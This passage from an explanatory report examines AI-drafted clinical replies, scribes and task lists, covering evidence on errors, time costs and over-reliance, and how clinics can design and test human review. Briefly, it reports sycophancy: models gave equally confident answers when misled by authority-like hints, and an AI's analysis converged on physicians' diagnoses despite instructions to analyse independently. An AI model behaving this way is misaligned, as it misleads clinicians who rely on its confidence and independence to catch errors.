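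The best commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions about what good replies contain, drafted replies to 100 partly synthetic messages. The drafts contained 43 per cent of what the clinicians had written, but only 20 per cent of the drafts' content matched the clinicians' replies. Seegmiller and colleagues estimate that the best models would reduce clinicians' edits by 25 to 26 per cent.

That figure needs some unpacking. Suppose the clinician wants to send a reply with 100 points:

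points already in the draft = 0.43 × 100 = 43

points in the whole draft = 43 ÷ 0.20 = 215

deletions needed = 215 − 43 = 172

additions needed = 100 − 43 = 57

She makes 229 changes. Deleting the whole draft and writing her own reply would take 315 changes (215 deletions and 100 additions), so editing the draft saves her 27 per cent, which is close to the published estimate. But if she had no draft, she would make only the 100 additions. Editing the draft saves her 43 of those additions but requires 172 deletions, so it saves time only if reading and deleting a point takes less than a quarter of the time it takes to write one.

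*AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), Dartmouth's announcement of the study, states that physicians may spend more time editing AI-drafted replies than writing their own. The arithmetic shows how that could happen, but the study didn't time anyone, and no clinician edited the drafts for actual use. In practice, clinicians don't edit a draft until it matches what they would have written. They often send a reply that is good enough, which saves time but may also let a mistake through.

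The match was poor partly because clinicians disagree with each other. Three experts each replied to the same 40 messages, and using one expert's reply as a draft would have reduced another's edits by only 24 per cent, slightly less than the best AI drafts did. Clinicians reviewing a task list would probably disagree similarly about optional tasks, so they may reject a task that isn't wrong.

Models without special training or instructions also included a treatment or testing plan in about 82 per cent of their drafts, compared with 19 per cent of the clinicians' replies. Only 2 per cent of these drafts included questions about symptoms, compared with 36 per cent of the clinicians' replies. Where a clinician would first have asked Mrs Pritchard how breathless she was, such a model would be more likely to propose a test. In a task list, each extra proposal is another item for somebody to check.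 Instructions or training only partly reduced the problem.

### Evidence that the tools help

Larger evaluations of AI scribes do report time savings. NHS England promoted the technology in January 2026, citing an evaluation of more than 17,000 patient encounters in hospitals, general practices, mental health services and ambulance teams. Hassey and Gooch (2026), in *The Silent Consultation, Where's Wally? & Nobody's Story*, report that appointments were 8.2 per cent shorter, and that clinicians saved two to three minutes per consultation and spent 23.5 per cent more time interacting directly with patients. Hassey and Gooch criticise scribes but don't dispute these figures.

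A shorter appointment saves time overall only if the clinician doesn't spend the time saved correcting the note in the evening. *For the record*, a review of scribes in dentistry and wider health care, notes that few studies measure editing. In one simulation, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. That would outweigh a saving of two to three minutes if the saving didn't already allow for editing, although writing a note from scratch takes time too.

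AI drafts may help more with discharge summaries, because these take so long to write. Stanford (2026) quotes a hospital physician who spends 15 to 30 minutes on each one. Starting in August 2025, the university tested a tool called MedAgentBrief for ten weeks on a 24-bed unit. Each morning, the unit's 11 physicians received an email with a draft summary for each of their patients, which they could use or ignore.

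In a pilot covering 384 discharges, physicians used AI-generated text in 57 per cent of the final notes, according to epocrates' *AI hospital summaries used safely, cut physician burnout* (2026). The main concern was missing details. TechTarget reports that the AI drafts had a low potential for harm and that the pilot was associated with modest time savings and less burnout.

This was a favourable setting for review. The physicians were looking after the patients, so they could compare a draft with what they had seen. They could also discard a poor draft and write their own summary. A task list is harder to ignore once its entries are in people's inboxes, because somebody has to delete or complete each one.

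Clinicians' impressions of time saved are a poor substitute for measurement. In the live pilots of drafted replies, many clinicians felt that their burden had fallen, although measured time savings were inconsistent. Correcting a draft may be less tiring than writing a reply from scratch, even when it takes just as long, and that is a real benefit for clinicians with many messages to answer.

Review also prevents many serious errors when people do it well. *For the record* cites work in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 per cent. It also warns that review may work less well for omissions.

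### A false diagnosis in London

In a 2025 case in London, an error got through even after a reviewer had noticed it. Nolan (2025), in *UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses*, reconstructed the case for *Fortune* from the patient's account and his medical records.

The patient was a healthy man in his mid-twenties who had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis. Around that time, a summary "generated by Annie AI" appeared in his record at his general practice. Anima Health's tool Annie summarises incoming documents and suggests diagnostic codes, which are standard labels that other software can search for.

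The summary described chest pain and shortness of breath, probably from heart disease, and stated that the patient had type 2 diabetes, but it didn't mention tonsillitis. It also listed his supposed drugs and their doses. It gave its address as "Health Hospital" on "456 Care Road" in "Health City", none of which exists.

According to Dr Matthew Noble, who spoke for the NHS, a medical summariser at the practice then checked the summary, spotted the mistake and began to correct it, but was distracted and "inadvertently saved the original version". The false diagnosis entered the record, and the patient later received an invitation to diabetic eye screening, a yearly check for people with diabetes. Nolan presumes the false summary led to the invitation.

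The patient opened the letter and briefly worried that he had diabetes without knowing it. He happened to have a routine blood test the next day, and the nurse questioned the diagnosis. When he told her he wasn't diabetic, they looked through his notes and found the AI summary. He then requested his full records and traced the diagnosis to the summary.

Noble called the case a one-off human error at a practice that makes "limited use of supervised AI". He said Anima only suggests codes and a summary, and a person must review every document before the practice files it or acts on it. Anima Health didn't answer *Fortune*'s questions. Another NHS employee told Nolan that such human errors are "fairly inevitable" when an AI system produces completely inaccurate summaries.

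Both views are partly right. If Noble's account is right, this wasn't automation bias, because the summariser didn't believe the software and only made a mistake when saving the file. But the false version existed only because the software had produced it, so an ordinary slip could put heart disease and diabetes into a healthy man's record.

The case also shows a weakness in counting accepted errors. The clinic's computer would record that the summariser had opened a wrong summary and saved it unchanged, which looks the same as over-reliance. A manager who saw only that record might send the summariser for training on relying too much on AI, when the problem was a distraction and a system that let the uncorrected version be saved.

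The false entry then created work for the screening service, which had no reason to doubt a diagnosis in the patient's record. An invitation to screening also doesn't usually look dangerous. The same could happen with Mrs Pritchard's clotting test once somebody has approved it.

### Errors that patients found

The London patient discovered the error partly by luck. Healthwatch's *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) describes several other people who noticed mistakes that health professionals had missed. Healthwatch England, which represents patients' views to the health service, commissioned a poll of 4,039 adults in April 2026 and collected 44 personal stories in a separate survey.

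One patient recognised a wrong diagnosis in an AI-written summary because they also worked in health care. The service eventually corrected the record, but described the mistake as a typo. Another patient, who has a communication disability, read AI-generated notes that didn't match what they remembered or had meant to say.

The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records*, which draws on a *Guardian* report of Healthwatch's warning, gives further examples. They fit the kinds of content error that affect task lists:

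| What the scribe did | Kind of error |
|---|---|
| Omitted an instruction to get a repeat prescription for migraine medication | Missing |
| Recorded advice to continue Prozac, which the doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed | Invented |
| Replaced a prescribed drug with one that has a similar name | Wrong content in a real task |
| Dropped "null" from "null demyelination", so a normal result read as nerve damage | Reversed meaning |

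The last two show how small a mistake can be. A reviewer who skims the note will see a real drug name or medical term in the right place, and nothing about the sentence will look odd.

The stories can't show how common such errors are. People chose whether to take part, and someone with a wrong diagnosis has more reason to write in than someone with an accurate note. One participant said a clinic letter was more accurate than earlier ones. Healthwatch says it is unclear whether scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians who write their own notes.

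NHS England's *Using AI enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* tells anyone who uses an AI scribe to check its output for errors before adding it to the record, and holds them responsible for keeping the record correct. Sixty-nine per cent of patients polled said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the professional clearly committed to checking the content.

Patients can catch some errors that professionals can't, because they know which symptoms they had and which drugs they take. Mrs Pritchard might well tell a clerk who phones about a clotting test that the hospital stopped her warfarin. She is much less likely to ask about a lung scan if nobody has told her about the nodule. Patients also have to know that there is something to check. Nearly 90 per cent of the 2,795 people with an appointment in the past year weren't aware of a scribe being used, although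 in many cases there may not have been one.

Relying on patients would also protect some people better than others, because it works best for those who read the notes, understand medical terms and feel able to challenge a doctor. The patient with the communication disability reported that even after two letters from a speech therapist, their doctors were unwilling to meet their needs or didn't know how.

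All this checking is verification work, even though it doesn't appear in a doctor's timesheet. In the London case, a summariser spent time correcting the document, a nurse investigated the diagnosis during a blood test, and the patient requested and read his full records. To find out whether a task list saves time, a clinic has to count the time of nurses who forward wrong tasks, clerks who cancel bookings and, ideally, patients who travel to appointments they didn't need.

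### Loss of skill

Verification may also become harder over the years if reviewers experience deskilling, which means becoming worse at doing a task alone after relying on software for a long time. AHRQ lists deskilling as a concern about over-dependence on AI. A review in the University of Edinburgh's *AI scribes may fail to capture patients' experiences* warns that AI scribes may cause deskilling and deprive clinicians of chances to learn clinical reasoning in the first place.

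Hassey and Gooch argue that when a scribe takes over the note, the doctor may lose the moments in which clinical thinking happens. To write "breathless on the stairs, worse since Tuesday", a doctor has to decide that these details matter and consider what they suggest, but can approve the same sentence without doing either. Gooch has stopped using his own scribe, and Hassey writes that his account resonated with many general practitioners.

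A doctor who has read hundreds of discharge letters learns that hospitals often mention unexpected scan findings in passing, and she looks for them. If software writes the task list for two years, she will get less practice at this and may become less likely to notice when the list leaves out a scan. She might still judge the listed tasks just as well, so counting the wrong tasks she rejects wouldn't reveal the decline.

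She may also know less about her patients. Even a skilled doctor won't know about the nodule if she hasn't read Mrs Pritchard's letter, but she can read it in five minutes. A lost skill takes much longer to recover, and a trainee who has always worked from proposed lists may never have acquired it. That trainee would be poorly prepared to run the clinic if the software failed.

These warnings describe what may happen, so they are much weaker evidence than a measured decline. To measure a decline, researchers could test how well doctors find the tasks in a set of letters without help, before they start using the software and again a year later. They would also need to test doctors who never used it, because a heavier workload or a change in how hospitals write letters could also lower the scores.

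The effect might be the opposite for some people. The AI drafts at NYU Langone led to more complete summaries, and a junior doctor who regularly sees good task lists could learn what to look for. She is more likely to learn this if she reads the letter and writes down her own tasks before opening the list.

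## How to design the review step

Most ways of making reviewers more careful also take some of the time the software was meant to save. The trials of these measures and the trials of wrong advice both studied diagnoses and other decisions rather than task lists.

### Links that make checking easier

A provenance link takes the reviewer from a task, such as "Repeat potassium and creatinine", to the sentence the task came from. This could reduce over-reliance on the AI by making the task easier to check. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five experiments with 731 participants in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. In their review of AI in medical education, Liu and colleagues also report that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify.

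Showing reviewers sources may also work better than showing them explanations. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations made people trust right and wrong suggestions alike, while sources helped them accept the right ones and reject the wrong ones. But the dermatology physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study often abandoned a correct answer when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

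The link from Mrs Pritchard's clotting test is useful only if it shows the date of the old medication list and any later entry about the same drug, in this case the discharge letter of 9 March. A language model that had detected the later entry would probably not have proposed the test, so a plain search for the drug's name is a better safeguard than using the same model to check again.

Layout matters less than designers might hope. In Zhang and colleagues' pilot, the software put charts beside the text and indicated when data were missing, but physicians rated the ease of finding information at 5.08, only slightly above 5, which meant no change.

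### Whether the doctor or the AI goes first

Cognitive forcing means designing a step so that people have to think before they can accept an answer, usually by making them commit to their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an early paper on the subject, argues that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

Later results are mixed. *If I Had All the Time in the World* (2023) describes an experiment in which radiologists who recorded a provisional diagnosis first were less likely to agree with the AI and found it less helpful. Less agreement helps only when the AI is wrong. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people judging psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three forcing measures failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations.

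Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested forcing with an AI that gradually failed. They asked 30 doctors and 18 final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Participants had read that the AI was 96 per cent accurate, but its actual accuracy fell from 90 per cent in the first ten recordings to 60, then 50 and finally zero. Half had to answer before seeing the AI's advice.

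Overall, the two groups did about equally well. In the last round, those who answered before seeing the AI's answer got 52 per cent right, while those who saw the AI's answer first got 65 per cent. Since every AI answer in that round was wrong and there were only two possible answers, their over-reliance rates were 48 and 35 per cent. Some of those errors would have happened without AI. But the first group's unaided answers were no less accurate in later rounds than in earlier ones, so some of them must have changed right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's. The researchers had also mismatched the sounds and pictures in the last round as an extra warning sign, which may have confused people.

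Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the participants doubted themselves more than the AI, since the participants' confidence in their own answers fell faster than their trust in the system. A doctor who has decided that Mrs Pritchard doesn't need a clotting test could similarly change her mind after seeing one on the AI's task list.

*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders using a version of GPT-4 that mostly gave good advice. Seventy American physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. One group saw the AI's opinion first, and the other answered first and could then revise their answers. In both groups, the AI could also produce a summary of where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, with a critique of each diagnosis.

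| | Score | Average time per case |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% | Not compared |
| AI gives the first opinion | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI gives the second opinion | 82% | 688 seconds |

The differences between the two AI groups in overall score and time could have been due to chance. But on the final diagnosis and next steps, physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.1 to 16). Next steps are the part of the trial that most resembles a task list. Everett and colleagues had set up the AI to suggest seven next steps, although the physicians had to name only three, so those who saw its answer first had more suggestions than they needed.

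*Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) also found that physicians who used AI during their reasoning did about as well as those who consulted it afterwards, and sometimes better. Neither result shows that seeing the AI's advice first is safe when that advice is wrong.

The doctor's answer can also influence the AI's. Everett and colleagues told the AI to analyse each case independently, but in a sample of 58 cases, its answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48 per cent of the time when the physician went first, compared with 3 per cent when the AI went first. If a clinic wants two independent opinions, the software should generate and save its task list before the doctor types anything it can read.

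Cognitive forcing also has drawbacks. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that stricter measures improve decisions but make a system less pleasant to use, and that too much interruption can harm performance. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that people give language models, cites work in which forcing made automation bias worse. It is therefore hard to justify making a doctor write a full task list before seeing each proposed one. For a small number of dangerous tasks, it is more reasonable to ask the doctor to make a single decision first, such as choosing a diuretic dose before seeing the suggested one, which takes a few seconds.

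### Explanations a reviewer can test

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared three formats of advice. GPT-4 wrote the advice, and they left its mistakes in. They randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of the formats. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and one or two scans.

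| What the radiologists saw | Gain in accuracy over no AI | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 5.0 points, possibly chance | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, each with a short reason | 2.5 points, possibly chance | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the explanation was also wrong. For the ranked list, the column refers to the top diagnosis.

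The step-by-step format seems to have helped radiologists see where the reasoning failed, but part of its advantage may have come from better advice. GPT-4's diagnosis was right in 80 per cent of cases in that format and 75 per cent with little explanation. In the ranked-list format, its top diagnosis was right in 65 per cent. The step-by-step group still did better after Spitzer and colleagues adjusted statistically for these differences, but it had no clear advantage when they kept only the cases in which all three formats were right or all were wrong.

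Other studies are less encouraging about explanations. In Jabbour and colleagues' experiment, explanations didn't clearly help clinicians. Bokov and colleagues cite a study in which explanations containing errors made physicians more likely to agree with a diagnosis. They also warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer.

An explanation on a task list should therefore consist of facts that a reviewer can check. "Clotting test recommended for safe anticoagulation" sounds sensible but gives the reviewer nothing to check. "The patient takes warfarin, according to a list from before her admission, so she needs a clotting test" lets the reviewer see the mistake of treating an old list as current, whether or not the model reasoned that way.

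### Showing doubt

Reviewers could focus on the doubtful tasks if the software marked them reliably. The accuracy figure and traffic lights in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* improved physicians' scores, but the trial tested the two cues together, so either might account for the improvement.

It was probably wise to base the traffic lights on other models rather than ChatGPT itself. When *Sycophancy in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* gave language models misleading hints that seemed to come from an authority, the models' stated confidence didn't differ significantly between right and wrong answers. If the old medication list misleads the model about Mrs Pritchard's warfarin, the model's stated confidence may be equally useless as a warning.

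A general accuracy figure could even make review worse. Schlicker and colleagues suspect that the advertised 96 per cent made participants trust an AI even while it was failing. A green light carries a similar risk because a reviewer may barely read the task beneath it. Three models given the same outdated list could also all approve the same wrong test. Marking specific problems is safer. A flag such as "Source older than the discharge letter" or "no kidney result since the dose changed" shows the reviewer what to check, and simple rules can detect both problems.

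### Approving tasks one by one or together

A bulk approval button saves many clicks, but it lets a doctor approve tasks she hasn't read. In *Understanding Clinician Perceptions of GenAI*, Fraile Navarro, Kocaballi and Berkovsky (2025) asked 38 Australian general practitioners to try three ways of copying information from a specialist's letter into the record. In the first, they selected and confirmed each item. In the second, they picked items from a complete list and confirmed once. In the third, the software had already ticked everything, and they could untick what they didn't want.

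Across the three kinds of documentation task in the study, the doctors generally preferred the middle level of automation, and they felt less safe with each increase. Over 70 per cent rated the lowest level as safe or safe with caution, while 30 to 35 per cent called the highest level probably or definitely unsafe. These are opinions about a prototype, and Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't measure how many errors got through.

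The mistake a hurried doctor makes depends on which tasks the software ticks in advance. If the doctor just clicks "confirm", Mrs Pritchard gets a needless clotting test when all four of her tasks start out ticked, and misses her potassium test when none do. Unticked boxes are better for dose changes, provided the software keeps any task the doctor has neither accepted nor rejected and shows it again for a decision. Bulk approval is easier to defend for a group of similar reminders than for a mixed list.

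### Reasons and second checks

A clinic can also require people to give a reason before they accept a high-risk task. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites an experiment in which making people consider why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance, compared with showing them ordinary explanations. Asking "Why might this task be wrong?" is better than asking "Why do you agree?", which a doctor can answer by copying the software's explanation.

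Reviewers' reasons also help a clinic understand how they use the AI's advice. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* asked radiology residents why they had changed their reading of a mammogram after seeing the AI's. Some had noticed a finding they had overlooked, while others trusted the AI more than themselves. When only their confidence had changed, the main reason was trust in the AI. If reviewers gave "the software suggested it" as their reason for accepting most dose changes, a clinic would know that they were deferring to the AI instead of checking its advice.

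Clinicians who had to type a reason for each of 60 tasks would soon type "appropriate" for all of them. The screen can instead require an entry only for the few tasks that need one, and the entry can be a fact. For example, before approving a change to Mrs Pritchard's diuretic, the prescriber might have to enter her latest creatinine result and its date, which the prescriber would need to look up.

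A second check by another role can catch what the first reviewer missed, but only if it is independent. Suppose that 50 tasks are wrong and each reviewer misses 40 per cent of the wrong tasks she checks:

after one reviewer = 50 × 0.40 = 20

after two independent reviewers = 50 × 0.40 × 0.40 = 8

If the second reviewer sees the first one's signature and approves half of the tasks without looking, she catches 60 per cent of the errors in the other half and none in the half she skipped. She therefore stops six of the 20 errors that reach her, and 14 get through. She would have stopped 12 if she had checked every task.

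Even reviewers who never see each other's decisions may miss the same things if they use the same misleading screen. A pharmacist with the dispensing records is more likely to notice that Mrs Pritchard has stopped collecting warfarin than a second doctor with the same outdated list. None of the trials described here tested this kind of second check, and it takes another person's time, so it makes most sense for dangerous drugs.

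### Planting errors to measure vigilance

Reviewers may not notice when the software gets worse. After Schlicker and colleagues' experiment, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 reported the decline. A clinic that relies on complaints to detect such a decline could therefore learn of it late.

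It can instead plant known errors and count how many its reviewers accept. To avoid risk to current patients, it can put past patients' letters in the queue, with the names changed and a false task added. The software must block the release of anything from these cases, because a reviewer can spot an error and still save it by accident, as happened in London.

To measure how many missing tasks go unnoticed, the clinic can also remove a needed task from a past patient's list and see whether the reviewer adds it.

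A small number of planted errors gives only a rough estimate of over-reliance. If reviewers accept 8 of 20, their over-reliance is 40 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 19 to 64 per cent. If they accept 40 of 100, the interval narrows to about 30 to 50 per cent. At two minutes each, 100 planted cases take more than three hours of staff time. Pooling results across a team is more practical than ranking individuals, who may also start hunting for the planted cases if their jobs depend on finding them. Staff should know that the programme exists, even though this may make them more careful than usual.

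### How to look for missing tasks

Spitzer and colleagues suggest that the ranked list misled radiologists partly by creating an "illusion of completeness", in which people stop considering anything not on the list. They didn't test this explanation directly, but it is a good reason for reviewers to look for missing tasks before they see the proposed list.

The doctor doesn't have to write a whole list of her own. She can fill in a short checklist about things that hospitals often leave for somebody else to follow up:

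| Question | Where to look | Answer for Mrs Pritchard |
|---|---|---|
| Are any results still pending? | The laboratory's list of unfinished tests | None |
| Which medicines did the hospital start, stop or change? | The discharge letter | Higher diuretic dose; warfarin stopped |
| Did any test show something unexpected? | The conclusion of each scan report | Nodule in one lung; follow-up scan advised |

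When the doctor has finished her answers, the software shows its four proposed tasks next to them. The nodule has no matching task, so she adds "Arrange follow-up scan of lung nodule", links it to the radiologist's report and enters the date the radiologist recommended. If the report gives no date, she has to choose one or ask for one. She also adds a task to tell Mrs Pritchard about the nodule, so that Mrs Pritchard can ask about the scan herself if nobody books it.

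The checklist also exposes the clotting test as an error, because the doctor has just written that the hospital stopped the warfarin. It doesn't show that the diuretic task is in the wrong inbox, so the routing rules need to prevent that mistake.

The software that wrote the task list shouldn't fill in the checklist. If it missed a nodule the first time, it could easily miss it again, and the checklist would then falsely reassure the doctor that the task list was complete. The laboratory can supply the pending results without any AI. Unexpected findings are harder to collect because someone has to read the reports, though a report's conclusion is usually much shorter than the discharge letter.

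Answering first didn't help the participants in Schlicker and colleagues' study, but they were giving a second opinion on a question that the AI had also answered. That result may not apply to the checklist, which covers things the AI may never have mentioned. The checklist still needs its own trial, because a doctor who has answered three questions may stop looking for a fourth problem, such as a home oxygen supply that nobody has arranged.

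### Sixty tasks a day

Suppose a doctor has 60 proposed tasks to review each day. The time she needs depends on how carefully she checks:

60 × 45 seconds = 2,700 seconds = 45 minutes

60 × 2 minutes = 120 minutes = 2 hours

In forty-five seconds, a clinician can read a task and glance at its source, but may not have time to look for a later entry that overrides the source. Two minutes per task would be better, but few clinics can spare a doctor for the two hours a day that would take, and they can't count on AI to free up the time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled three studies of clinicians using language models and found no overall difference in time. The estimate was 0.4 minutes longer with AI, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 4 minutes shorter to 5 minutes longer.

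A doctor with 45 minutes can give every task the same brief look or spend more of the time where a mistake would do the most harm. A graded review might work like this:

| Harm if the task is wrong | Examples | Tasks | Time for each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Dose changes, blood thinners | 12 | 2 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Medium | Routine blood tests, most referrals | 18 | 45 seconds | 13.5 minutes |
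| Low | Reminders, routine bookings | 30 | 10 seconds | 5 minutes |
| All | | 60 | | 42.5 minutes |

The doctor spends the full two minutes on each high-risk task, and the whole review still takes just under 45 minutes. The doctor will probably miss more errors among the 30 low-risk tasks, but the tradeoff is good if those errors mostly cause wasted trips and phone calls.

Some of the time saved by graded review can go towards finding missing tasks. If the clinic gets eight discharge letters a day and each checklist takes three minutes, the checklists take 24 minutes a day. Graded review and checklists together take 66.5 minutes, a little over half the time needed to check every listed task for two minutes. Checking only the listed tasks wouldn't prompt anyone to look for Mrs Pritchard's nodule.

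### Can the software be trusted to grade the risk?

A serious objection to this scheme is that if the AI decides which tasks are dangerous, its worst mistakes may get only ten seconds of review. In Basu and colleagues' study of a similar task, language models missed most of the hazards in patients' messages. The evidence on models' stated confidence is no more reassuring.

Fixed rules can do much of the grading without the AI's judgment. The record system identifies prescriptions however the model describes them, so a rule can send every dose change to the high-risk group. Other rules can use the patient's data, for example by moving all blood tests up a level for people with weakened kidneys. Zhang and colleagues' rule that a missed check makes a case urgent works this way. The AI may still raise a task's grade, but it shouldn't be able to lower it.

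*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in real clinics, used grades in another way. It tracked how often the software's first and final marks for its advice on a visit were red. If fewer final marks are red, clinicians may be fixing the problems, although the same AI gives both marks.

Fixed rules don't fully answer the objection. For example, a rule based on the type of task would have classed the test booking for the patient with the swollen leg as low-risk. The rules would also have to depend on why the doctor wanted the test, and somebody would have to anticipate that danger.

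The clinic can look for such cases by giving a random tenth of the low-risk tasks the full two minutes. This covers three tasks a day and adds 5.5 minutes, bringing the graded review to 48 minutes. Over 20 working days, the doctor would check 60 low-risk tasks this way. If 2 per cent of low-risk tasks were really dangerous, she would expect to find about one, but the chance of finding none is 0.98⁶⁰, or about 30 per cent. A month with no dangerous tasks found is therefore weak evidence that the grading works, though sampling would quickly reveal a badly wrong rule.

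Graded review still seems better than giving every task 45 seconds, because equal time also implies a judgment about risk. It implies that a reminder and a dose change are equally dangerous, which nobody in the clinic believes.

### Who reviews each kind of task

Grading determines how long a review should take. The clinic must also decide who does the review and what happens when that person is away. The next table is a starting point for a clinic like Mrs Pritchard's. The roles would depend on local law and standing orders, and the deadlines would depend on the patient's condition.

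| Kind of task | Who reviews it | What they must see | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a dose, such as the diuretic | A prescriber, preferably the patient's own | Current dose, symptoms, weight, and latest potassium and creatinine with dates | The duty prescriber gets it the evening before the deadline; the dose doesn't change by default |
| Monitor a high-risk drug, such as a clotting test for warfarin | A prescriber, with a pharmacist as second check | Whether the patient still takes the drug, and the date of that information | The duty pharmacist checks with the patient; the order stays pended |
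| Routine blood test, such as potassium | A nurse if a standing order covers the patient, otherwise a prescriber | The request, the due date and any later result | The duty nurse gets it two days before the test is due |
| Follow-up scan, such as for the lung nodule | The doctor responsible for the patient | The radiologist's advice, the recommended date and whether the patient knows | A named deputy gets it after three working days; it stays open until someone books the scan or records why not |
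| Specialist appointment | A nurse confirms the urgency, then a scheduler books | The reason, the latest acceptable date and any new symptoms | The shift supervisor gets it after one working day |
| Instruction for the patient | A nurse | The letter's exact words, current medicines and any communication needs | Another nurse phones the patient before the instruction takes effect |
| Form or reminder with no clinical decision | A clerk | The due date and the original request | It goes to the top of the supervisor's list of unclaimed tasks |

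Silence doesn't count as approval for any of these. Liu and Liu propose withholding an action, or reducing the software's authority, when the conditions that justified it no longer hold, and a missing reviewer is a clear example. Withholding a clotting test does Mrs Pritchard no harm, but withholding an action isn't always safe. If nobody signs for her potassium test, a dangerous result could go undiscovered, so in each row the task also passes to another person.

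Duty staff need time to handle unanswered tasks. If six of the 60 tasks go unanswered each day and each takes two minutes, the duty staff have 12 more minutes of work, often at the end of a shift and about patients they don't know. If the clinic doesn't include that time in the rota, the tasks may sit unopened in a second inbox.

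## How to test the system before it affects care and after

Even with sensible routing rules and a careful review screen, a clinic may not know how often the whole system fails. Testing in stages lets it find out while few or no patients are at risk. The clinic should decide beforehand which results would make it stop, because people can easily explain away a disappointing number after months of work. The limits in this table are suggestions.

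| Stage | What it can show | What should stop progress |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective comparison on past letters | How many needed tasks the software finds, and how many of its proposals are right | It misses more high-severity tasks than clinicians do, or repeats a dangerous mistake that no fixed rule can block |
| Silent mode on live patients | Whether the software copes with late letters, missing data and real volumes | Results are clearly worse than on past letters, or tasks appear for the wrong patient |
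| Reviewer test with planted errors and missing tasks | What staff catch and what they let through | Staff lose more high-severity tasks with the list than without it |
| Limited release with a comparison group | Whether patients get the care they need on time | The list contributes to serious harm, or staff complete fewer high-severity tasks on time |
| Monitoring | Whether the system is getting worse | Errors reach a limit that the clinic set in advance |

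### Comparing the software with several clinicians

For the retrospective comparison, two or three clinicians each list the tasks in the same set of past discharge letters, without seeing the software's list or each other's. They should have the chart as it stood when the letter arrived. If it included later entries, they could learn from a June scan report that Mrs Pritchard had needed a scan in March.

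In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a similar answer key for treatment plans. Twenty chief physicians from 15 institutions wrote the requirements for 40 cases without seeing the answers from the software or the physicians in the study. Of the 240 requirements, 101 were acceptable only under certain conditions, and the key also recorded reasonable disagreement. An answer key for task lists could mark some tasks as optional, so that including them does not change the software's score.

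Independent lists also help a clinic estimate what everybody missed. Suppose one doctor lists 90 needed tasks and a colleague lists 80, with 72 on both lists. The colleague found 72 of the first doctor's 90 tasks, or 80 per cent. If she finds 80 per cent of all needed tasks, then

estimated total = 80 ÷ 0.80 = 100

tasks on at least one list = 90 + 80 − 72 = 98

About two tasks are therefore on neither list. The true number is probably higher, because doctors tend to overlook the same things, such as a nodule mentioned in passing. The software may have found some of these tasks, so another clinician who doesn't know where a proposal came from should judge it before anyone counts it as an error.

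The same numbers provide a fair target for the software. If the first doctor's list were the answer key, her colleague's recall would be only 80 per cent, so software with the same recall would be doing about as well as a colleague.

The clinic should run each letter through the software several times, because language models can give different answers to the same input, as *PhysicianBench* showed through repeated attempts. If the software creates orders, the clinic should also use a program to check that those orders exist in the record system, as Liu and colleagues did.

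### What to measure

Overall recall can hide the most dangerous omissions. In this made-up example, clinicians have graded 1,000 needed tasks by how much harm a patient could suffer if nobody did them:

| Severity | Needed tasks | Found by the software | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| Medium | 400 | 350 | 87.5% |
| Low | 500 | 470 | 94% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The software finds 90 per cent of all tasks but only 80 per cent of the most important ones. The clinic should also break down precision by severity.

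For routing, a table of intended and assigned roles is more useful than a single accuracy figure. Here is another made-up set of 1,000 tasks:

| Right role | Sent to a prescriber | Sent to a nurse | Sent to a clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescriber | 180 | 18 | 2 |
| Nurse | 30 | 265 | 5 |
| Clerk | 5 | 15 | 480 |

The software routed 925 tasks correctly. Of the other 75 tasks, 50 went to someone more qualified than necessary, which mostly wastes time. The remaining 25 went to someone who may not have the authority or knowledge to handle them, as happened with Mrs Pritchard's diuretic.

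Time to completion should be measured from the arrival of the letter to the last necessary step, which for a blood test is somebody reading the result. The share of needed tasks completed by their due date is a good main measure because it also reflects missing tasks, misrouting and slow review. Average completion time can mislead because it leaves out tasks that were never completed. If a clinic completes 90 of 100 potassium tests within a week and forgets the other ten, its average will look excellent, but the share completed on time will include the ten as failures.

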